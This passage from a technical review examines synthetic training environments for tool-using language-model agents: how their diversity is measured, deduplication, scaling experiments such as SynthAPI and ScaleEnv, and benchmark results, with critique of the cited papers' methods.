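| New rule types | 0 | 0 |
| Situations with a different correct action | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

An agent that had memorized the first firm's rules would act correctly in all four situations at the music studio but in only one at the second bicycle firm. Both word-based measures still make the studio look like the more valuable addition, and it does give an agent practice with unfamiliar tools. Counting rule types doesn't reveal this difference either, because the second firm only changes values and drops a rule.

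Zhang and colleagues, whose position paper distinguishes new tasks from new environments, propose a measure based on behaviour. They define the distance between environments E and E′ as

d(E, E′; H, Π) = sup over π in Π of D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) ).

Here π is a way of acting, Π is the set of ways the developer tries, and H is the number of steps. Each z records what the agent observed, what it did, and what signal it got back in one step. D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distance between the two environments is the largest difference that any tested way of acting reveals. If it is zero, the environments look the same to the agent, even if their code differs.

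Applied literally, this measure would also treat the bicycle firm and the music studio as different, because their records contain different names. It could give the two bicycle firms a distance of zero if their rules appear only in the policy document and the verifier, since the same tool calls would produce the same responses. A developer could translate all names into a common vocabulary and treat the policy document as an observation, but then rewording a rule would count as a difference even if its meaning stayed the same.

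### What the papers found about duplicates

Castellani and colleagues treat two tools as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.85. They link all such pairs and, within each linked group of three or more, repeatedly drop the tool with the most near-duplicates until no pair reaches the threshold. They report that 9% fall above the threshold, presumably meaning 9% of tools, because 9% of all pairs would give the average tool more than 6,000 near-duplicates. Most of the overlap is between neighbouring tasks and subfields, and little is between fields. Because they consider removing duplicates optional, the published collection may still contain several thousand near-duplicates.

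Wang and colleagues use the same threshold, but for descriptions of whole apps, so the two results aren't comparable. Their filter leaves many similar apps in the collection. A random sample of 100 names from Agent World Model includes three pet-sitting services (PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop), two marketplaces for virtual goods and two schedulers for volunteer shifts. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 30 pet-sitting services. The true number is probably lower, since pet-sitting stands out partly because it happens to be common in this sample.

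As evidence of diversity, Wang and colleagues report that the distance between embeddings stayed stable as the collection grew. If this is an average over all pairs, it would hardly detect duplicates. Take 500 different domains with an average distance of 0.34 and add an exact copy of each. The average becomes

0.34 × (1 − 1/999) ≈ 0.3397,

although half the collection is now redundant. The distance from each domain to its nearest neighbour would reveal the problem immediately, because it would fall to zero.

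Wang and colleagues also generated 100 domains with each of three models. The average distance was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. They conclude that the diversity comes from the pipeline rather than the model. Changing the model made little difference to the average distance, but these figures don't show whether the three models produced different domains or similar ones.

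The average overlap in code between domains was 0.4% for tool endpoint names and 18.3% for all code tokens. A program that compares the structure of functions found no two functions from different domains that were at least 50% alike. This is surprising in a collection of 35,062 tools, because code that fetches a customer by number should look much like code that fetches a pet by number. The program's settings may have excluded such cases. The low overlap in names is easier to explain, since `list_bikes` and `list_boats` count as entirely different.

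*ASTRA* removes duplicates only when tool names match exactly, so it can merge two weather tools that share a name but behave differently, and keep two identical tools that have different names. Its RL pipeline uses embeddings to add irrelevant tools to each task, some similar to the necessary tools and some not. It excludes tools from the same field as a necessary tool, because near-duplicates could make training unstable. The added tools make it harder to choose the right tool but add no rules to follow.

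### From 15 seeds to 300 topics

A language model that has to list business topics tends to repeat itself. Sun and colleagues therefore have AgentSkiller's model expand 15 broad seeds, such as healthcare and finance, in five directions:

- to a neighbouring business, as from hotels to airlines and car rental
- to the overlap between two industries, as from healthcare and finance to medical billing
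- to the next stage of a process, as from job searches to employee onboarding
- to a specialty, as from healthcare to dental services
- to the work of a particular role, as from hospitals to nurse scheduling

The model proposes 20 topics at a time until there are 300. Each label has one to three words, and the pipeline discards labels it already has. The paper doesn't describe comparing the labels' meanings at this step, so `pet_care` and `pet_services` could both count toward the 300.

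A language model reads all 300 topics at once and extracts the kinds of record they share, such as students and courses. The pipeline then builds several services around each kind of person, rather than one business for each topic. A server in cloud computing and a server in IT management become the same kind of record, which keeps the data consistent but removes some of the difference between the two topics.

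The finished AgentSkiller dataset is unevenly spread across sectors. Delivery and logistics make up 24.5% of it, healthcare 21.8%, and payments and finance 15.5%. Sun and colleagues favoured these sectors for their strict rules. The imbalance can be measured by the effective number of sectors, 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is one sector's share. Ten equal sectors would give 10. AgentSkiller's three largest shares keep its number below 7.6, however many other sectors there are.

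About two-thirds of AgentSkiller's tasks (11,763 of 17,704) combine services, such as a hospital and an insurer. These tasks give the agent new sequences of actions, but most of their rules come from the separate services' policies. The only new rules are those that link the services or reconcile any conflicts between their policies.

Jeong and Yoon spread AgentMercury's companies over 14 industries and 50 countries, which makes 700 combinations with about seven companies each. A different country changes names, addresses and currencies, but it changes an operator's rules only if the model also includes local law or custom.

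### Variety in the rules themselves

The published measurements cover topics, tools and code much better than rules. EnvScaler's short rulebooks contain about 880 rules in total, but that count doesn't show how many are distinct, because the same rule, such as a limit on open orders, could appear in dozens of businesses.

AgentSkiller has the most to measure because it has a policy document for every service. Sun and colleagues analyze the data's sectors, the links between domains, and the complexity of the conversations and the errors in them. They also list the most common words, including "authorized", "assignment" and "validate", as a sign that the tasks involve strict policies. But these words could equally be common because many services repeat the same few rules about logging in and checking arguments.

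The rules that connect AgentMercury's services may also be less varied than its companies. A rule that a late bike return needs an invoice and a rule that a new employee needs an email account would follow the same pattern, in which an event in one service requires something to be created in another.

The debt-collection study comes closest to measuring how much rules differ, but its counts of changed states, transitions and question routes measure only the structure of a procedure. Changing a rule from two payment requests to three would not affect these counts.

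Removing near-duplicate topics can reduce the variety of rules. Three pet-sitting services with different cancellation rules would be ideal for teaching an agent to read the policy document, because little else would differ between them. A filter based on embeddings might delete two of them and keep three unrelated businesses that all allow free cancellation for 24 hours.

A developer can check how diverse a collection is without classifying any rules. The developer first runs a capable agent with and without the policy document, as Yao and colleagues did on τ-bench. A large drop in score without the document shows that it matters, but a hundred copies of one unusual rulebook would produce the same drop. The developer then swaps the documents of similar domains, such as two pet-sitting services, and keeps each domain's original verifier. If the agent reads its document and its score still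 doesn't fall, the two rulebooks are effectively the same for those tasks.

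## Which kinds of variety improve transfer

Diversity measures describe a collection of domains, but only a training experiment can show whether an agent learns more from a varied collection. Such experiments are easy to misread because adding domains usually means adding tasks too. If an agent does better after training on a hundred domains than on ten, the cause may be the variety or just the additional tasks.

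### How many levels a game-playing agent needs

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) separated the number of levels from the amount of play in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games whose levels come from a program. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Every agent played for 200 million steps, so those with fewer levels replayed them more often.

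In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close that gap. In many games, agents with larger training sets eventually did better even on the levels they had trained on.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each episode starting at level one and ending at the first failure. The agents learned to pass the first several levels, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

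The figure of 10,000 doesn't carry over to customer service, because these networks started with no knowledge and a new level is more like a new set of records for the same shop than a new business. But the design is a good model for later work because it changes the variety while keeping the amount of training fixed.

### SynthAPI's four controls

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, ran the largest such experiment with language-model agents. Their pipeline at Apple, SynthAPI, generates simulated apps, each with its own database and tools, and has four separate controls:

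| Control | What it sets | Range in the experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Number of apps | 8 to 64 | A music player as well as a shop |
| T | Task instructions per app | 8 to 1,024 | "Buy a red mug" and "return my last order" |
| S | Starting databases per instruction | 1, 2 or 4 | "Buy a red mug" in shops with different stock |
| D | Batches of data in each database | 1, 2 or 4 | Extra products and orders that the agent must look past |

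The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. Raising D makes each database larger but adds no tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 64 apps in eight categories, such as shopping, finance and messaging. The apps have 10,472 tools (a median of 144 per app) and 458,752 tasks. Each task passed the usual acceptance test.

A strong model, GLM-5.2, then attempted each task up to four times, and Szot and colleagues kept the first success as a training example. They used SFT to train 849 Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on different selections of these examples.

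The comparison of the trained models uses a score that combines success rates on two tests. AppWorld measures transfer to an external benchmark, and 100 tasks from four new SynthAPI apps measure transfer to new apps from the same generator. A score of 0 is the model's level before training, and 1 is the best result that any of the trained models achieved.

### Few apps for a small budget, many for a large one

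Szot and colleagues first held S at 1 and D at 2 while spreading the same number of tasks over different numbers of apps. The 9B model did best with 8 apps when there were 64 to 512 tasks, and clearly best with 64 apps when there were 4,096 or more.

The number of tasks per app may explain this. With 512 tasks spread over 64 apps, the agent gets only eight examples per app, which gives it little practice using any one app's tools together. With 8 apps, it gets 64 examples of each. At 4,096 tasks, even the 64-app collection has 64 examples per app, while the 8-app collection has 512, and another task in a familiar app probably adds little. The agents still had new tools to practise with, because 1,024 tasks used a median of only 51% of an app's tools.

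Every app had at least eight tasks, so the smallest 64-app collection had 512 tasks. Below that size, there was no 64-app model to compare with the 8-app models.

The best number of starting databases per instruction also rose with the number of training examples, from one at up to 512 examples to two at up to 4,096 and four beyond that. When there were many examples, repeating an instruction with a different database taught the agent more than adding a new instruction did. The largest amount of distracting data also helped most when there were many tasks.

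Szot and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with SimSAT, a generated dataset from a team that shares members with theirs. With up to 512 tasks, using 32 apps generally gave worse results than using 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps gave better results than 16. This is some evidence that the crossover isn't specific to SynthAPI, although the range of sizes was small.

### A formula for the trade-off

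Szot and colleagues summarize the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a trained model's score from the make-up of its training data:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is the ceiling, the highest score possible with this many apps, databases and distractors. The second factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches with T instructions per app. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of a quantity adds the same amount to the curve's input, which raises the score less and less as the curve flattens. The other five values come from fitting the formula to the results separately for each model size.

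For the 9B model, c₀ is −0.25, c_A is 0.236, b₀ is −0.41, b_T is 0.495 and ν is 1.46. With S at 1 and D at 2, these values reproduce the crossover. Each cell shows the ceiling, the share reached and the resulting score:

| Tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.67 × 0.90 = 0.60 | 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 × 0.93 = 0.62 | 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.61 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 × 0.96 = 0.64 | 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.67 |
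| 4,096 | 0.67 × 0.97 = 0.65 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |

Performance with the 8-app collection nears its maximum after fewer tasks, and further tasks add little. The 64-app collection has a higher maximum but needs more tasks to approach it.

To test the formula, Szot and colleagues held out the quarter of training runs that used the most computation, up to 16 times as much as any run used for fitting. The predictions were off by 0.0285 on average. A similar formula that uses only the total number of tasks was off by 0.1706, six times as much. This simpler formula has four fitted values instead of five, so flexibility explains little of the difference. It does worse because it predicts the same score for every collection of the same size, whether the tasks come from a few apps or many.

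The average held-out error was 0.051 for the 4B model and 0.004 for the 2B model. The root-mean-square error for the 2B model was also 0.004. The two measures agree only when all the errors are about the same size, which suggests that very few of the held-out runs used the 2B model.

The formula also can't show which kind of variety matters most. It multiplies A, S and D together, which assumes that doubling the apps, the databases per instruction or the distracting data has the same effect. Szot and colleagues tested only three values each of S and D, so their results give little reason to expect that a hundred databases per instruction would make up for having few apps.

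### Two recipes with 32,768 tasks

Szot and colleagues then compared two collections of the same size. The task-heavy collection has 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, one database per instruction and D = 2. The varied collection has 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and D = 4. For the 9B model, the formula predicts a score of 0.75 with the task-heavy collection and 0.83 with the varied one.

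The table gives success rates in percent. It also includes models trained on Nemotron-Agentic, an NVIDIA dataset of 335,000 episodes in which a language model simulated the tools, and models trained for four passes on all of SynthAPI's data. ASTRA-Bench, which is separate from the *ASTRA* collection, tests a personal assistant on requests that depend on the user's own data.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Nemotron | Task-heavy | Varied | All data |
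|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, challenge set | 4B | 14.7 | 17.5 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| | 9B | 26.4 | 20.8 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| | 27B | 61.5 | – | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 4B | 57.4 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| | 9B | 71.8 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| | 27B | 80.2 | – | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 4B | 27.3 | 15.9 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| | 9B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
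| | 27B | 54.4 | – | 59.6 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| New SynthAPI apps | 4B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| | 9B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| | 27B | 20.0 | – | 64.0 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

The varied recipe scored higher in every comparison, including those on AppWorld's easier normal set, but its advantage was smaller for larger models. The average advantage across the three outside benchmarks in the table was 3.9 points for the 4B model, 2.3 for the 9B model and 1.4 for the 27B model. Since the recipes differ in all four controls, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the extra apps.

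On AppWorld, more data helped more than a better mixture did. The full collection has 14 times as many tasks as the varied recipe but the same 64 apps. Training on all of it raised the 4B and 9B models' AppWorld scores by another 21 points, compared with 3 to 7 points for changing the mixture. But on new SynthAPI apps, the additional data made almost no difference. Szot and colleagues show that variety matters more as a collection grows, but in their results the number of tasks can matter too.

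A modest amount of this training can slightly harm a strong model. The 27B model did worse on ASTRA-Bench with either recipe than without it, and the varied recipe also lowered its score on AppWorld's normal set from 81.8% to 81.0%.

Szot and colleagues report that their full SynthAPI collection beat the Nemotron data by 30.5 points on average. The varied recipe's advantage over Nemotron, with about a tenth as many episodes, works out at 22 points. Part of either advantage may come from practice with the test format. In every test, the agent looked up tools through SynthAPI's interface and called them by writing Python, exactly as in SynthAPI's training examples. Models trained on Nemotron did worse than untrained ones in five of eight cases. The comparison with Nemotron is therefore weaker evidence about variety than the comparison between the two recipes, where both models had practised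 the same format.

Szot and colleagues list other limits. They used only SFT, because running RL for hundreds of collections would have cost too much. SynthAPI has no simulated user, and each training task involves a single app. They fitted the formula to data from one generator and don't claim it holds for others.

The biggest gap for an operator is that the training data contains no policy document. The agent's prompt gives the user's name and contact details, the date, the request and advice on using the tools, but no business's rules. Every task can also be completed with the tools, so the agent never has to refuse. In the formula, A stands for variety in tools and records, and no term stands for the number of different policies. The results don't show whether an agent would learn more from ten policies for one shop than from one.

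### ScaleEnv: more domains, same number of tasks

Tu and colleagues tested how the number of training domains affects transfer. ScaleEnv generated 16 domains, including wedding planning, job seeking and pet care, with about 50 tools each. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on these domains using RL with a simulated user, without SFT first.

In the scaling experiment, the total stayed at 1,024 tasks. The task counts that Tu and colleagues list for each domain imply this design:

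| Domains | Tasks per domain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 512 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 8 | 128 |
| 16 | 64 |

They tested the models on τ²-bench and on VitaBench, whose tasks involve food delivery, in-store services and online travel. Scores on both benchmarks rose each time the number of domains doubled, and were still rising at 16 domains. The number of tasks was fixed, so extra data can't explain the gains.

Some of the gain may come from which domains were added, not how many. Each larger collection contains the smaller ones, so the curve shows only one order of adding domains. If one of the last eight happened to resemble the tests, the resulting gain would look like a benefit of variety. To check for this, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on two different sets of four domains. The average VitaBench score rose from 9.8% to 13.8% with one set and to 13.3% with the other, which is reassuring. They describe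 the sets as non-overlapping, but both contain job seeking.

The curve shows pass@4, which is a lenient measure for customer service because it requires only one success in four attempts. Tu and colleagues also conclude that the variety of environments matters more than the number of tasks, but they never varied the number of tasks.

For the main results, they report average success rates, shown here in percent:

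| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 38.4 | 50.9 | 59.5 | 63.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 30.5 | 37.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 21.5 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 30.9 |
| VitaBench delivery | 18.3 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 31.3 |
| VitaBench in-store | 14.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| VitaBench travel | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| VitaBench, several services at once | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

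ScaleEnv's training tasks have no policy documents, while τ²-bench requires agents to follow long ones. Tu and colleagues take the gains on τ²-bench as a sign that their agents learned to follow constraints in a new form, though the gains could also come from handling tools and customers better. The 32B model didn't improve on the airline tasks, where the arbitrary rules make the policy document matter most.

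The quality of the domains also mattered. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a version of the data they hadn't checked by running its tools and tasks. The model's average score across the three τ²-bench domains rose only from 30.1% to 32.5%. Training on checked data raised it to 38.5%. Adding domains that don't work properly may therefore help little.

Other projects also report that more environments help. In *ToolVerse* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 422 raised a model's BFCL score from 35.0% to 37.5%. In *Agent-World* (2026), a different system from Agent World Model, the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with almost 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. That total gain includes the effect of training at all, as well as the effect of adding more environments. If each new environment also added its own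 tasks, results like these would not separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more tasks.

*EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

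### DIVE: new kinds of tools

A developer can also vary the tools within a single style of task. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 373 working tools for general use and for finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Its pipeline gives a language model a random set of 15 to 50 tools, lets it look things up, and then has it write a question that the results answer. The tasks have no customer, no policy and no records to change.

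Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning and compared two ways of expanding the data. One kept the number of tasks at 12,000 and increased the subject areas from one to four. The other increased the number of tasks from 12,000 to 48,000 but used only web search and browsing. On benchmarks outside the training data, the model trained on the more varied collection did consistently better, with a quarter as many tasks.

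This is a weaker test of variety than it seems, because the two collections contain different kinds of task. The search-only questions mostly require finding information, while many of DIVE's also require calculating something from it. Even a small, uniform set of DIVE tasks might therefore have suited the tests better than the search-only questions did. Difficulty is a less likely explanation, if the number of tool calls reflects it. In collections of 48,000 episodes each, the search-only tasks averaged 15.2 calls and DIVE's averaged 11.1.

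A better-controlled experiment started with 12,000 finance tasks and expanded to 48,000 tasks in two ways. One version added new combinations of the same finance tools, and the other also added tools from other subjects. Both had about the same number of different tool combinations. New combinations alone helped a little and soon stopped helping, while new kinds of tools brought larger gains that lasted longer. For a business simulator, this suggests that adding tools with different functions would help more than recombining a fixed set of refund and booking tools.

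Some of that gain may come from overlap between the subjects in the training data and the tests. The tests include a medical benchmark and several financial ones, so adding medical tools to the training data could help with medical questions directly.

Chen and colleagues also report that RL increases the benefit of variety. Models trained on one subject area scored 4.6 points higher after RL than after SFT alone, and with four areas the difference was 5.6 points. But the RL data also grew from 800 to 3,200 tasks, so the larger training set could explain the additional point.

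Narrow training can also make a model worse at other tasks. WebExplorer-8B is an earlier web research model that several of the same researchers helped build from Qwen3-8B. It beat Qwen3-8B by wide margins on research tasks but scored 17.8% on the medical benchmark, where Qwen3-8B scored 38.4%.

### What makes a single environment less harmful

At Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied that damage directly in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; ALFWorld, a simulated household; SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

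They measured two properties of each environment. One was the average length of the text that the agent sees at each step. The other was the average number of steps in an episode, counting every failure as the maximum of 50, so it reflects how hard the tasks are as well as how long. The last column averages the success rates that they report for the other three environments:

| Training environment | Characters per step | Steps per episode | Average change in the other environments |
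|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 points |

These figures are for one of two starting models. Training made it worse in every environment it hadn't trained in, so the best training environment is the one that did the least harm. The other starting model got slightly better at Sokoban after training elsewhere, but worse in the other tests. The two environments with both long observations and long episodes did less damage than the others. Realism seems to matter less, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld simulates a fairly realistic household. However, the averages cover different sets of tests, and four environments are far too few to separate the effects of two properties from those of everything else that differs between them. Liu, Guan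 and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

They did rule out the explanation that Sokoban and SciWorld did less harm only because the agent had learned less there. They continued training in Sokoban until the agent's improvement there exceeded the improvements in ALFWorld and WebShop. The Sokoban agent still ranked ahead of the agents trained in those two environments.

#### Adding irrelevant text

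To test the effect of longer observations, Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, in half of the training episodes. They left the task, the actions and the reward unchanged.

The results cover 15 pairs of training and test environments, counting two starting models separately. The additional text raised the success rate in 11 pairs, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The average gain was 2.8 points. For one model trained in WebShop, for example, the additional text raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 17.0% to 25.8%.

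This experiment changes only the observations, so it is stronger evidence than the comparison of four environments. One of the suggested additions is a random WebShop page on a monitor in the ALFWorld household. An agent trained with such pages would have seen some of WebShop before being tested on it, which might explain part of the gain from ALFWorld to WebShop.

SynthAPI's distracting data has a similar purpose, and both methods seem to help an agent pick out what matters. Neither teaches it to follow different rules, because the correct action stays the same. A useful variant for customer service might be a longer policy document in which most rules don't apply to the current request.

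#### Warm-up and written reasoning

The two starting models differ in their preparation. One had a short period of RL in WebShop. The other also had an SFT warm-up on episodes from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, but not Sokoban. The table shows success rates in percent before and after further RL in another environment:

| RL environment | Test environment | In the warm-up? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
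|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4 → 15.0 | 38.3 → 34.0 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 20.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 12.8 | 14.1 → 9.0 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5 → 14.0 | 14.1 → 9.8 |

The warm-up protected the agent's skills in the environments it covered but made the agent more likely to lose its skill in Sokoban, which it left out. Because Sokoban was the only environment left out, that effect could be specific to it. Still, it is a reason to include many kinds of business in the SFT stage that usually comes before RL. If that stage covers only shops, later RL may erode what the model already knew about banks.

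Written reasoning had the largest effect. Liu, Guan and colleagues repeated the training with agents that chose actions without first writing out their reasoning. These agents sometimes did as well or better in the environments they had trained in. One trained in ALFWorld reached 77% there, compared with 73% for an agent that reasoned. In other environments, the agents without reasoning did worse in 13 of the 17 pairs with results for both kinds of agent. The most extreme drop was in WebShop, where the warmed-up model trained in ALFWorld solved 30.5% of tasks with reasoning and 1.0% without.

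The paper reports some of these losses as drops of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the raw scores are a better guide. They are consistent with the results from Lin and colleagues' card game, where written reasoning also preserved most of the models' performance when the rules changed.

### When to add another domain

SynthAPI and ScaleEnv seem to disagree about small collections. With 512 tasks, Szot and colleagues (SynthAPI) got better results from 8 apps than from 64, while Tu and colleagues (ScaleEnv), with 1,024 tasks, kept gaining as they went from 2 domains to 16.

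The number of tasks per domain explains most of the conflict. ScaleEnv's most varied collection still had 64 tasks in each domain. In SynthAPI, 64 apps were already clearly ahead with 64 tasks each, and the fitted formula puts the crossover for the 9B model between 16 and 32 tasks per app. In the SimSAT data, 32 apps overtook 16 when each had 32 tasks. All three sets of results are consistent with a rough rule that developers should write a few dozen tasks per domain, then spend the rest of the budget on new domains. The exact number probably depends on the model, the complexity of the tools and the training method (SynthAPI used SFT and ScaleEnv used RL).

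In RandomWorld, adding tasks helped much more than adding tools. Its tools all came from the same set of data types, so additional tools may have brought little that was new, much like DIVE's new combinations of finance tools. This could explain why RandomWorld looks like an exception.

None of these experiments varied an operator's written rules. SynthAPI's control S comes closest, because it repeats an instruction in a database where the same sequence of calls may no longer work. A fifth control, R, could keep the instruction and database the same but change the rules that determine the correct outcome. The number of tasks would then be N = A × T × S × R, and a developer could hold N fixed to find out when an agent learns more from a new rulebook for a familiar business than from a new business.

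## Results on benchmarks the generated domains were not built from

SynthAPI and ScaleEnv varied a collection's make-up to find out what helps. Most developers run a simpler test. They train a model on the finished collection and try it on benchmarks that other people made. Six pipelines have results of this kind:

| Pipeline | Models trained | Method | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler (2025) | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 30B | SFT in two stages | Filtered episodes, number not given |
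| EnvScaler (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | SFT, then RL | About 9,000 episodes from 140 domains, then RL in the other 51 |
| Agent World Model (2026) | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | RL | 3,315 tasks in 526 domains |
| AgentSkiller (2026) | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | SFT | 11,522 episodes |
| AgentMercury (2026) | Qwen3.5-4B | RL | Tasks in its generated companies |
| Agent-World (2026) | 8B and 14B models | RL in repeated rounds | 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools |

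The next table gives scores in percent for the 8B models, except for AgentMercury, where the scores are for the 4B model. MCP-Universe tests agents on real services that use the Model Context Protocol, EnterpriseOps-Gym tests office workflows, and AIME is a school mathematics competition.

| Pipeline | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | τ²-bench | 32.0 | 50.6 |
| | ACEBench, all parts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
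| EnvScaler | τ-bench | 38.2 | 44.8 |
| | BFCL, multi-turn part | 28.9 | 41.9 |
| | ACEBench, agent part | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Agent World Model | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| | BFCL, all parts | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| AgentSkiller | τ-bench | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| | τ²-bench | 32.0 | 60.2 |
| | ACEBench, agent part | 29.1 | 68.0 |
| AgentMercury | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| | AIME 2026 | 45.9 | 56.0 |

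Agent-World's average score over parts of BFCL, τ²-bench and MCP-Mark (another test of MCP services) rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The average doesn't show which parts account for the improvement.

Every score in the table went up, but some of the gains are tiny, and the averages include domains where scores fell. Agent World Model raised the 4B model's MCP-Universe score from 6.15% to 6.70%, a gain of one task. The same training lowered that model's τ²-bench airline score from 21.0% to 19.0% and the 14B model's retail score from 65.4% to 63.6%. EnvScaler's smallest model fell from 16% to 14% on τ-bench's airline tasks. After SFT, RL lowered that model's τ-bench average from 17.4% to 16.3%, although it helped the larger models. Song and colleagues suggest that small models explore less well and are more easily misled by faulty rewards.

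AgentMercury's larger gain was on AIME, a test with no tools, customers or company rules. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of ten percentage points is about three problems. If the gain is real, RL in the generated companies improved the model's general reasoning, which may also explain some of the gain on office workflows.

Later models have surpassed the 2025 scores. AgentScaler's 30B model scored 55.3% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which was then close to the much larger Kimi K2's 65.8%. AgentSkiller's 14B model has since reached 91.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 has reached 99.3%. Newer base models have also overtaken some of the trained ones. Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.1% on the airline tasks in OpenRouter's run, while none of these pipelines brought a Qwen3 model above 60%. However, the two figures come from different test set-ups, and Qwen3.5's developers may have used similar training data.

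Developers of large models use synthetic environments. Wang and colleagues describe a DeepSeek-V3.2 pipeline that creates thousands of executable environments, and note that DeepSeek released neither the pipeline nor the environments. According to Fang and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2 used a tool simulator to generate the tool results in its multi-turn training episodes. A model's benchmark score can't show how much synthetic environments contributed, because the rest of its training also affects the score.

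### The same untrained model with different scores

Four of the papers start from Qwen3-8B, but they report different scores for it before training. Song and colleagues report 60.0% on ACEBench's agent part, while Fang and colleagues report 29.1%. On BFCL's multi-turn part, it scores 28.9% in the EnvScaler paper and 43.9% in the Agent World Model paper. Some of these gaps are larger than the gains from training. The tool-call format may explain part of the ACEBench gap, since Song and colleagues changed the benchmark's code so that each model could use its native format.

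The AgentSkiller results are the most affected. Sun and colleagues say they compared each model before and after training, with GPT-5.2 playing the customer in τ-bench and τ²-bench. But their scores for untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B match those in Fang and colleagues' paper to the decimal on every test, and that paper appeared before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The scores from before and after training therefore probably come from different set-ups.

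On ACEBench, Sun and colleagues also tested the 8B model that had only EnvScaler's SFT, and it scored 70.0%, close to the 71.7% in Song and colleagues' own test. If the two set-ups are similar, the untrained model would score about 60% in Sun and colleagues' test, as it did in Song and colleagues'. AgentSkiller's 8B model, at 68.0%, would then have gained about 8 points instead of 39.

The choice of simulated customer matters most in telecom, where the customer has to carry out part of the repair. AgentSkiller's 14B model rose there from 26.9% to 91.2%, and a more capable customer could account for some of that gain, but probably not most of it. Sun and colleagues report only 35.7% for a 14B model trained on EnvScaler's data, and they presumably ran that test themselves with the same customer, since Song and colleagues published no such result.

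Comparisons between AgentSkiller's own models avoid the problem. One set of models trained on the 5,941 episodes that involve a single business, and the other trained on all 11,522, including those that join several businesses:

| Model | Training episodes | τ-bench | τ²-bench | ACEBench, agent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Single business | 40.0 | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| 4B | All | 60.0 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
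| 8B | Single business | 47.2 | 53.6 | 76.0 |
| 8B | All | 52.1 | 60.2 | 68.0 |
| 14B | Single business | 45.4 | 71.2 | 78.0 |
| 14B | All | 67.2 | 79.1 | 78.0 |

The full set helped all three models on τ-bench and τ²-bench but lowered the ACEBench scores of the smaller two. Sun and colleagues credit the joint tasks for the gains. But the full set also has almost twice as many episodes, so more single-business episodes might have helped as well.

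### One RL step across many domains

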